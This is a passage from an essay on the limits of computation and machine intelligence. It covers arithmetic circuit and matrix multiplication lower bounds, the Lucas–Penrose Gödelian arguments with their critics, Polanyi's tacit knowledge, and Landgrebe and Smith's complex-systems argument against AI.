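The limit applies to circuits that add and multiply. Ordinary computers work on bits and are modelled by Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Computational Complexity explains that the bound does not carry over to Boolean circuits, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker. One sign of this is how easy algebraic circuits are to analyse. One can test whether an algebraic circuit of the VP kind computes anything other than zero by putting in random numbers and checking whether the result is zero. No fast procedure is known for the corresponding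 question about a Boolean circuit, which is whether any input makes it output 1. P versus NP concerns machines that work on bits, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it remains open after the two proofs.

### How fast anyone can multiply matrices

OpenAI's other lower bound of November 2026 settled a question about matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. The school method for multiplying two n by n matrices computes each of the n² entries of the answer as a sum of n products. That takes n³ multiplications, so the method has exponent 3.

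In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method still works when the entries are themselves matrices. One can therefore cut each large matrix into four blocks, apply the method again to each of the seven block products, and so on. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

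Improvements followed for half a century, most of them tiny. The main ones appear in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026):

| Date | Exponent | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| – | 3 | school method |
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Alman and five colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind |
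| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

The exponent cannot fall below 2, since the answer has n² entries. Many researchers hoped to reach 2, which Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described as multiplying in n² steps. Nobody could prove this impossible, because the best lower bounds were fixed multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and a fixed multiple does not change the exponent.

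OpenAI's October method worked for complex numbers. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it to every field, meaning every number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also proved that no combination of the method's ingredients gives an exponent below 2.25. Like the n log n bound for comparison sorting, this limit applies to only one approach, and a new ingredient might have avoided it.

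A month later, on 24 November, OpenAI ruled out that possibility by proving that any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n by n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions are free. For n = 10,000 that is 5 × 10⁸, compared with 10¹² for the school method. At that size the bound is only five times the number of entries in the answer, so it doesn't rule out much better methods, but the exponent is now known to be exactly 2.25.

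Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the proof. It starts by supposing that some method achieves an exponent below 2.25 by a fixed margin. Such a method could repeatedly shrink a certain type of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. But these networks have a proved minimum size, and enough rounds of shrinking would take them below it, so no such method exists.

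The theorem is about circuits that do arithmetic, and a computer can do things with numbers that arithmetic gates cannot, such as read their digits. For example, a computer can find both 3 × 7 and 5 × 7 with one multiplication, 3,005 × 7 = 21,035, by splitting the result into 21 and 35. This trick doesn't beat the bound, because multiplying longer numbers takes more bit operations, but it shows why the proof does not automatically apply to computers.

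For Boolean circuits, exponent 2 is still possible. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), considers it likely that the same bound holds there and that nobody will prove it for a long time. Mathematicians have had little success proving lower bounds for Boolean circuits. OpenAI's matrix paper also contains one for testing whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that it was the first for a problem of this kind to grow faster than the length of the list, n. It exceeds n only by a power of a logarithm, so it is far weaker than a bound of n^2.25. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, extends a bound of this type to some forms of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true.

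Gasarch compares the matrix result with the ancient problem of trisecting an angle with a ruler and compass. For a long time, he notes, people "knew" that this was impossible but had no proof and no idea what one would look like. He had felt much the same about the exponent. If 2.25 had stood for 35 days, he would have believed it was optimal, but a proof had never occurred to him. Pierre Wantzel proved the trisection result in 1837. A ruler and compass can construct only lengths that come from whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots. Trisecting a 60-degree angle would require constructing a solution of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and none of its solutions is such a number. Wantzel's proof is final, but it assumes an unmarked ruler. Archimedes had described a way to trisect any angle with a ruler that has two marks on it.

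### Physical limits

Physics also limits machines, but present machines are far from the best-known limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An AI chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, which is the minimum energy for erasing some 170 million bits. An ordinary circuit for such an operation erases perhaps a few thousand. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If its synapses transmit 10¹⁵ signals a second, a high estimate, each signal uses about seven million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The limit therefore allows machines as energy-efficient as the brain, and much more efficient ones. It also applies only to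 erasing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can in principle compute without erasing anything, by keeping enough of a record to run every step backwards.

### When partial success is enough

Most computer scientists who accept these theorems do not think the results put machines at a disadvantage to people. Some philosophers argue that human insight escapes these limits, but nobody has shown a general human method for the halting problem, and Fermat's few lines occupied mathematicians for centuries. Nobody can work out the permanent polynomial of a large table in their head either. A machine that fails at such tasks may still think as well as a person. The theorems refute von Neumann's sentence as worded, but they do not support the Princeton doubter's claim that machines cannot think.

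The theorems also require success in every case, which users seldom need. Termination provers, for example, are tools that try to show that a given program always stops. A typical one looks for a quantity that shrinks each time the program repeats a loop and cannot shrink forever. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder when a is divided by b. The second number gets smaller each time and cannot go below zero, so the method must stop. In the 2000s Microsoft researchers used a prover called Terminator on Windows device drivers, because a driver that never finishes can freeze the computer.

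When a prover finds no such quantity, it can report that the result is unknown. This option keeps it consistent with Turing's theorem, which guarantees that every reliable prover will fail on some programs but does not establish how often programmers write them. Sometimes an even weaker answer is enough. For example, someone who only wants to know whether a program finishes within a minute can run it for a minute.

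Approximate answers can also be much faster to compute than exact ones. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a procedure that estimates the permanent polynomial for any table without negative entries. It uses random choices, gets within 1 per cent of the true value with high probability, and takes time that grows as a fixed power of n. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and nobody knows a fast procedure for it. But if going straight from one city to another is never longer than a detour, a method from 1976 quickly finds a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

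In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that P = NP would bring fast procedures for a great many hard tasks, but that "we are running out of examples" of real problems that still need it. The exception he names is breaking codes, where a partial or approximate answer is usually worthless.

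## The view that proved limits bind machines but not people

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people are not machines, because for any machine there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot produce but a person can see. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with all of a person's cognitive abilities, even in principle (*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

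### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

The argument relies on the theorem that Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it applies to any formal system that meets three conditions:

- A machine can check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules.
- The system contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, is more than enough.
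- The system is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.

For every such system F there is a true sentence of arithmetic, G, that F does not prove. Feferman points out in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that a slightly stronger condition than consistency is needed to show that F does not prove the negation of G either. The logician J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough to show that F proves neither the sentence nor its negation.

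To construct G, Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof. The question of whether proof number y proves formula number x then becomes a question about two numbers, which a machine can answer by calculation. G is the sentence "no number is the number of a proof of formula number g", where g is the number of G itself. If F proved G, that proof would have a number, and F could prove by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G. F would then also prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G, which means G is true.

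Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. The claim that F is consistent can also be written as a sentence of arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic is enough to prove that this sentence is equivalent to G. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument and the replies to it

Lucas's argument has five steps:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system.
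2. A machine that models the mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G that this machine cannot produce.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The machine therefore cannot do everything a person can. The same is true of every other machine, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who believes the mind is a machine, moves first by specifying one, and Lucas replies with its G. The mechanist may then improve the machine, but Lucas can always find a G for the new one.

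Turing had answered what he called the "mathematical objection" in 1950. He noted that nobody had offered any proof that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that a person who beats a machine in this way has beaten only that one machine. Lucas replied to this last point that he was asking only whether a mind could be the same as a machine, not whether minds are better than machines. If a mind were the same as a particular machine, it could not beat that machine. This is correct, but it doesn't show that a person can beat every machine.

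The philosopher Carl Hempel and the logician Hartley Rogers questioned the first step. They suggested that a machine could adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop any that led to a contradiction, as mathematicians do. Lucas answered that such a machine would choose its assumptions either at random, which would not look intelligent, or by rules, in which case Gödel's theorem would apply again.

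This view does not hold for a machine that can withdraw its assertions. Suppose a machine labels every program "runs forever", then runs them all side by side and changes a program's label to "stops" if it stops. Each label is right from some point on, even though no machine can print a correct and complete list of the programs that run forever. But nobody can tell in general when a label is final. Gödel's theorem limits what a machine can assert once and for all, whereas mathematicians, like this machine, sometimes retract what they have published.

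Putnam found a gap in the fourth step in 1960, when he criticised an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. A person can prove only that if a machine is consistent, then its G is true. The machine can prove this too, since it follows from Peano arithmetic. To do better, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and Lucas admitted that "there is no absolute proof of this".

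It can be very hard to tell whether a system is consistent. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain test. If some number failed, Peano arithmetic could prove that it failed, which would contradict the new axiom. The system is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was when Koellner wrote. No machine can recognise consistency in every case, so Lucas cannot assume that a person can without assuming his conclusion.

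Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas objected that an inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people reject most statements and give up beliefs they find contradictory. He regarded human inconsistencies as occasional malfunctions. This seems reasonable for contradictions that people notice, but some remain hidden for years. Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic looked sound to him until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Before then, someone who trusted the system and used Lucas's method would have declared its G true when it was false. Lucas replied that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. That may justify making the assumption, but his argument requires it to be true.

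### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in his Gibbs lecture of 1951. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle, or both. The problems he had in mind concern whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

Suppose that some machine proves exactly the same sentences of arithmetic as an ideal human mind, and that this mind proves only truths. The machine then also proves only truths, so it is consistent, and there is a true sentence that it cannot prove. It cannot prove the sentence's negation either, since the negation is false. The mind proves exactly what the machine proves, so it can never prove or disprove the sentence.

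Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that reason can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He allowed that a machine might match human mathematical ability even though we could never be certain that everything it proves is true. Benacerraf raised the same possibility in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), where he argued that a person may be a Turing machine but be unable to know which one.

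Koellner describes later theorems that make this possibility precise. They use a formal system with axioms about machines, truth and what an ideal mind can prove. These axioms favor Lucas by letting the ideal mind prove, for example, every truth of logic, even those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. William Reinhardt proved that in this system the mind cannot know that any particular machine is its equal. But he also proved that a machine equal to the mind can exist without contradiction. Timothy Carlson showed in 2000 that the mind can even know, without contradiction, that some machine is its equal, though not which one.

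This is another case where the order of the quantifiers matters. Someone can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Lucas's reasoning rules out a person knowing which machine they are, but it doesn't follow that they are not a machine. Koellner concludes that nobody can prove Lucas's claim without assumptions beyond those of this system.

In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (1968) explained that he meant his argument as a way to refute any specific version of mechanism once a mechanist has proposed it, not as a direct proof. But a mechanist can hold that the mind is some machine without being able to say which. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, argues that if a computer does simulate all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works. That would limit people's knowledge of themselves.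 Daryl McCullough came to a similar conclusion in a review of Penrose's book, which Sarma (2006) quotes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*.

The ideal mind in these theorems has unlimited time and never makes a mistake. Real mathematicians will prove only finitely many theorems, and some machine could print them all. So even if the ideal mind surpasses every machine, it does not follow that real mathematicians will ever prove a theorem that no machine can.

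### Penrose's two arguments

The first argument in *Shadows of the Mind* concludes that mathematicians do not find truths with a "knowably sound algorithm", where "sound" means that it never yields a falsehood. Penrose was describing the methods of mathematicians as a community, used without error, so individual mistakes don't count against his argument. His conclusion is close to what Gödel had already said, and a very similar claim is provable in the system Koellner describes. But mathematicians may still use a sound algorithm that no one can know is sound.

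In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) called it possible but far-fetched that natural selection had produced an algorithm for mathematical reasoning. He argued that mathematicians can settle questions that go beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and that an algorithm that powerful would have been of no use to our remote ancestors. He thought it more likely that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational. But a mechanist can give the same explanation for a computational ability. A general capacity for learning and reasoning could have evolved because it helped people find food and deal with one another, and people could have applied it to set theory much later.

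Feferman found several logical errors in the book, and Penrose accepted the corrections, though Feferman did not think the errors undermined its main conclusions. Feferman himself found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, because mathematicians use rules of thumb, insight and experience rather than generating one proof after another until they reach the theorem they want. But he thought Gödel's theorem did nothing to support this view.

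Penrose supposed that people know a system is consistent because they understand what it is about and see that its axioms are true. One of Feferman's objections was that logicians can often instead prove that the system is consistent if another, more trustworthy one is. A machine can check such a proof, so accepting a system's G does not always require the kind of insight Penrose had in mind.

Penrose's second argument is meant to work even if people don't know that their methods are sound. It goes roughly as follows:

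1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof open to people. Penrose abbreviates this as "I am F".
2. Then F is sound. So is F′, which is F with "I am F" added as an axiom.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just shown, by human reasoning, that if I am F, this sentence is true. F′ contains human reasoning and the axiom "I am F", so it should be able to prove the sentence.
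5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) found this argument much more interesting than the first. He objected that the contradiction arises whether or not we are machines, because it comes from assuming that we can know our own methods are sound. Penrose replied that he needed soundness only for statements that a particular Turing machine never halts, and that this restriction avoids the contradiction.

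Later critics doubted that the argument still works with such restrictions, because "I am F" is not a statement about whether a machine halts. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that the argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to every statement, including statements about truth. Such a notion leads to the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true". The usual ways of avoiding the paradox either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or require further assumptions.

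Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested Penrose's second argument in DTK, a consistent system in which statements about truth can apply to one another, and found it invalid there. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend the two steps that Koellner rejected, arguing that they are legitimate when restricted to statements of arithmetic, but still regard the argument as partly inconclusive.

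### Each gap can be repaired

In Lucas's game, the person has to find a truth that the machine misses. Another very simple machine can also do this, although it seems to require insight. The reason is easiest to see in terms of programs, using an idea that the logician Emil Post developed in 1944.

Every program can be given a number. The task is to list the programs that never halt when run on their own number. Program x "lists" a number n if it halts on input n. Any machine that prints a list can be put in this form by having it halt only when n appears. Now suppose everything program x lists is correct.

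1. If program x listed x, it would halt on its own number, so x would be an incorrect entry.
2. Program x has no incorrect entries, so it does not list x.
3. Program x therefore never halts on x, which makes x a correct entry that it misses.

Logicians call a set productive if a procedure can take any program that lists only members of the set and find a member that the program misses. Here the procedure just repeats the program's number. A machine that repeats whatever number it receives could therefore play Lucas's side of the game against any program whose entries are all correct. It could not identify which programs those are, so it would sometimes name an incorrect entry, but nobody has shown that people can always identify them either.

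Once we know that program x misses the entry x, we can build a better program that lists x as well as everything that program x lists. All the new program's entries are correct, but it misses its own number, y. A third program can add y, and so on. Because every repair follows the same rule, a single program can make all of them and list x, y and every later addition. Lucas considered a similar machine, with a "Goedelizing operator", and he was right that it too misses something. Von Neumann's challenge therefore succeeds against any particular missing entry, since naming the entry is enough to build a program that lists it. But it doesn't refute the claim that every correct program misses some entry, because the same three-line argument applies to each repaired program.

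For a formal system, the corresponding repair is to add its G, or the statement that it is consistent, as a new axiom, but this does not always work. Feferman gives the example of Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The axiom is false, but the enlarged system is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom. Adding the true statement that the enlarged system is consistent creates a contradiction, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The repair is safe if the original system proves only truths.

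In a 1939 paper on what he called ordinal logics, Turing studied how far such repairs can go. Ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Stage ω comes after stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and combines all the earlier systems. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. Each new stage adds the statement that the previous system is consistent. If the first system is Peano arithmetic, every truth of the form "this program never halts" is provable by stage ω + 1. In 1962 Feferman proved that a stronger kind of axiom, which states roughly that whatever the previous system proves is true, eventually yields every truth of arithmetic.

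These results don't provide a machine that proves all those truths, because someone has to choose how to describe the infinite stages. A system at stage ω or later needs a program that generates the stages before it, and many programs can do this. To prove a given statement, Turing used a program that generates the stages properly only if the statement is true. He recognised that this assumes the statement is true, and gave Fermat's last theorem as an example. No machine can list all the proper descriptions of stages without including some improper ones. This is a difficulty for Lucas too, because a person who wants to outdo a machine at a remote stage must first recognise that the description of that stage is proper.

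### An argument from Gödel to physics

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, use Lucas's and Penrose's arguments to argue that the universe cannot be a simulation, since a simulation would have to be an algorithm. They suppose that a final theory of physics would be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms, strong enough for arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, it could not prove every truth that can be stated in its language. They take Lucas and Penrose to have shown that "non-algorithmic understanding" can reach truths beyond formal proof, and propose adding a further set of axioms, too complex for any machine to list, to certify the truths that the theory cannot prove.

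The argument has the same weaknesses as the arguments it borrows from Lucas and Penrose. It also overlooks the difference between simulating a universe, which requires a computer to work out what happens next, and proving every truth about it. For example, a computer can run any program step by step even though no machine can determine in every case whether a program will halt.

Faizal and colleagues also cite results on undecidable questions in physics. One result is that no algorithm can determine, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But like the halting problem, this is a limit on answering an infinite family of questions, not any single one. It also doesn't imply that any physical process takes a step that a computer could not calculate.

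They also misstate a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin as showing that a theory cannot settle any sentence above a certain complexity. If n is a number with a billion random digits, the sentence "n = n" is extremely complex, but it has a one-line proof. Chaitin's theorem covers only statements that a particular string of symbols has no description shorter than a certain length. Beyond some length, a theory cannot prove any statement of this type, although infinitely many are true.

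Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, reached the more modest conclusion that unless space-time is fundamentally discrete, physicists can never decide whether a given theory is the final one. This limit would apply to physicists whether or not their minds are machines.

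## The view that human abilities cannot be described precisely enough to build

Someone can accept that machines could do anything people can fully describe, yet still expect machines to fall short because nobody can describe everything people do. At a discussion in Manchester in October 1949, Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, told Turing that a machine is fully specifiable and a mind is not. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the surviving notes of the meeting, records Turing's reply that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. Von Neumann had also doubted that anyone could fully describe visual analogy, but he thought a machine might see anyway, whereas Polanyi concluded that no machine could fully represent a mind.

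### Skills that nobody can put into rules

Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) states the rule they follow, though nobody learns to ride by memorising it. To correct an imbalance, the rider steers into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. At 5 metres a second and an angle of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres.

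Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, described how the British police assembled a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins. The likeness was only one clue among others, yet people recognise an acquaintance at a glance. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his summary, "we can know more than we can tell". He also cited an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not say which syllables they were.

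Questioning skilled people more carefully may not help. Polanyi pointed out that a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play, and written instructions are useless to someone who cannot apply them. A person who has memorized a driving manual still has to find out at the wheel what its words mean in practice. Polanyi concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Blum (2010) explains in *Michael Polanyi* that Polanyi thought this was true even of formal logic, because somebody has to understand the symbols and accept that a proof proves something.

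The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related case against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the time worked from facts and rules that programmers typed in. Dreyfus considered someone betting on a horse race. The horse's age, past results and jockey are usually enough to judge by, but occasionally the result depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A programmer can't list every fact that might matter. Adding more facts requires rules about which ones are relevant, and then rules about when to apply those rules. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and place in a culture already make some things stand out as important. He was largely right about programs of that kind, and researchers have mostly stopped trying to write common sense out by hand.

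Turing had discussed a similar argument in 1950, that people cannot be machines because they have no complete set of rules of conduct. For example, a driver might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal could show both. Stopping seems safest, but may cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but disagreed that this shows people are not machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which are precepts a person can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". To be a machine, a person only has to be subject to laws of behaviour, and need not know what they are.

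Failing to find laws of human behavior is weak evidence that there are none. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Although the program consisted entirely of rules, he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

Turing's distinction shows that a skill nobody can explain may still be mechanical. Polanyi allowed that people might one day find out how cyclists balance. A machine could then use that knowledge, even though a rider cannot. In 2019 engineers in Delft demonstrated a bicycle that stayed upright above about 4 kilometres an hour because a motor steered it towards the side on which it was falling.

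### Uses that cannot be listed in advance

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman gave a more general reason why some descriptions might be impossible. An engine block can power a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts on its corners. Its uses depend on what a person wants and what else is available, so no list of them can be complete. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since the fact that the block can hold down paper doesn't imply that it can crack coconuts. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argued that an algorithm is confined to the possibilities its programmers gave it, whereas an organism can find new ones.

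It is probably true that nobody can list every use of an engine block, but it doesn't follow that a machine cannot find new uses. Suppose that each motor in a robot arm can take one of 100 settings ten times a second. One motor then has 10¹²⁰⁰ possible sequences of settings in a minute, which is a finite number. The combined sequences for all the motors include everything the arm could do with an engine block in that time, without any list of uses. The difficulty is finding a useful sequence among so many and recognising it as useful.

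Programs have sometimes managed this on a small scale. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek over many millions of games, in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers had not known was possible. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could object that the researchers had fixed both the physics of this world and the players' goals. Their paper emphasises that organisms have goals of their own. But that concerns where a machine's goals come from, and a machine can still find unforeseen ways to achieve a goal that somebody has given it.

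### Complex systems and missing models

The most detailed recent version of this view comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that no machine will ever equal human intelligence, or even that of a crow. In outline, their argument is:

1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
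2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So such a machine is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains one difference. In Newton's mechanics, mass and velocity are enough to work out how any two bodies interact. In a living cell, different proteins have different roles, and these roles can change. Energy also flows constantly through a complex system, its behaviour depends on its history and surroundings, and its range of possible states can change.

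Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They object that computers can only run models, so faster computers don't help if nobody has an adequate model. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), a reply to another philosopher, they compared the best possible emulation of a mind to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Landgrebe and Smith mean that such models are mathematically impossible, just as a solution to the halting problem is. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they offer no comparable proof. Turing's proof covers every program, whereas Landgrebe and Smith explain why each known type of model fails, which shows at most that no known method works. They add that a new method would have to be a greater advance than the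 invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton might have said the same about the physics that calculus made possible.

Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their opponents could use the book as a guide to the obstacles they need to overcome. Such a guide would be close to what von Neumann wanted from doubters, which was a precise statement of what a machine cannot do.

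The second step requires more than an intelligent machine needs. A differential analyser was a calculating machine with continuously moving parts, and its answers varied slightly. Turing admitted that a digital computer could not predict the exact value it would give for π. But the computer could choose between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a machine could hold a conversation as well as a person does without predicting what any particular person would have said, which people cannot predict either.

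### A gamble in which the average misleads

The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that the physicist Ole Peters devised. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability.

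The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

If four players each start with $100 and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two rounds, they end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead, and a very few of them hold most of the money.

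The gamble shows that an average over many people can be a very poor guide to what will happen to one of them. A program that learned only the 5 per cent average growth would give almost every player bad advice. But the gamble doesn't show that a program cannot learn a non-ergodic process. Although wealth is not ergodic here, the multipliers follow the same rule in every round, so a program could watch a few thousand rounds, estimate the two multipliers and their probabilities, and then calculate both the average result and the typical one.

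Landgrebe and Smith recognise that this example is unusually simple. They warn that success in modelling the gamble would not carry over to real complex systems, which they say lack such regular patterns. That may be true, but then the difficulty comes from the missing patterns, and the gamble provides no evidence that real complex systems lack them.

The standard guarantees for machine learning from examples require that the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. If the distribution changes, good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution will always change.

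A program can learn to predict a process that is not ergodic. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The average over many such experiments is 50 per cent heads, but no single experiment settles at 50 per cent, so the process is not ergodic. A program can usually work out which coin it is watching within a few tosses and predict well from then on. A learner may also do well without a guarantee that the examples it learns from will resemble what it meets later, since people learn without one.

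Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. But an adult has years of experience, and natural selection shaped the newborn's brain over a very long period. If these count as preparation, a machine might be prepared too.

### What networks can represent and what physics allows

In 1989 mathematicians proved a result that might seem to refute Landgrebe and Smith. They showed that neural networks with a single intermediate layer are universal approximators. This means that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some such network stays within that margin of the function throughout the range. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network should be able to produce it.

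Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training on a finite set of examples would ever find the right network. The theorem also assumes a fixed function and a bounded range of inputs, whereas new kinds of situation keep arising in the world. Both points are sound. Like McCulloch and Pitts's theorem, this one guarantees that a network exists without providing a practical way to get it. But these gaps in the theorem are no evidence that a network can't learn a given ability.

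The other result is Deutsch's principle, a conjecture about physics that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer should be able to simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody has proved the principle, and that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, and would not predict how an open environment would behave.

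The last point is weak, because a brain doesn't predict its whole environment either, and a working copy of one would be as intelligent as the original. The point about measurement is much stronger, but it changes the kind of limit they are claiming. They say that a complex system's behaviour may be computable once its equations and starting conditions are known, but that the models are unobtainable in practice. The halting problem is different, since no program can solve it, whatever anyone knows. If the obstacle is that people cannot obtain the right model, it matters whether a machine could acquire one without anybody writing it.

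### Learning in place of description

In 1950 Turing estimated that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might take sixty programmers fifty years to write. As a faster way, he suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. He noted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

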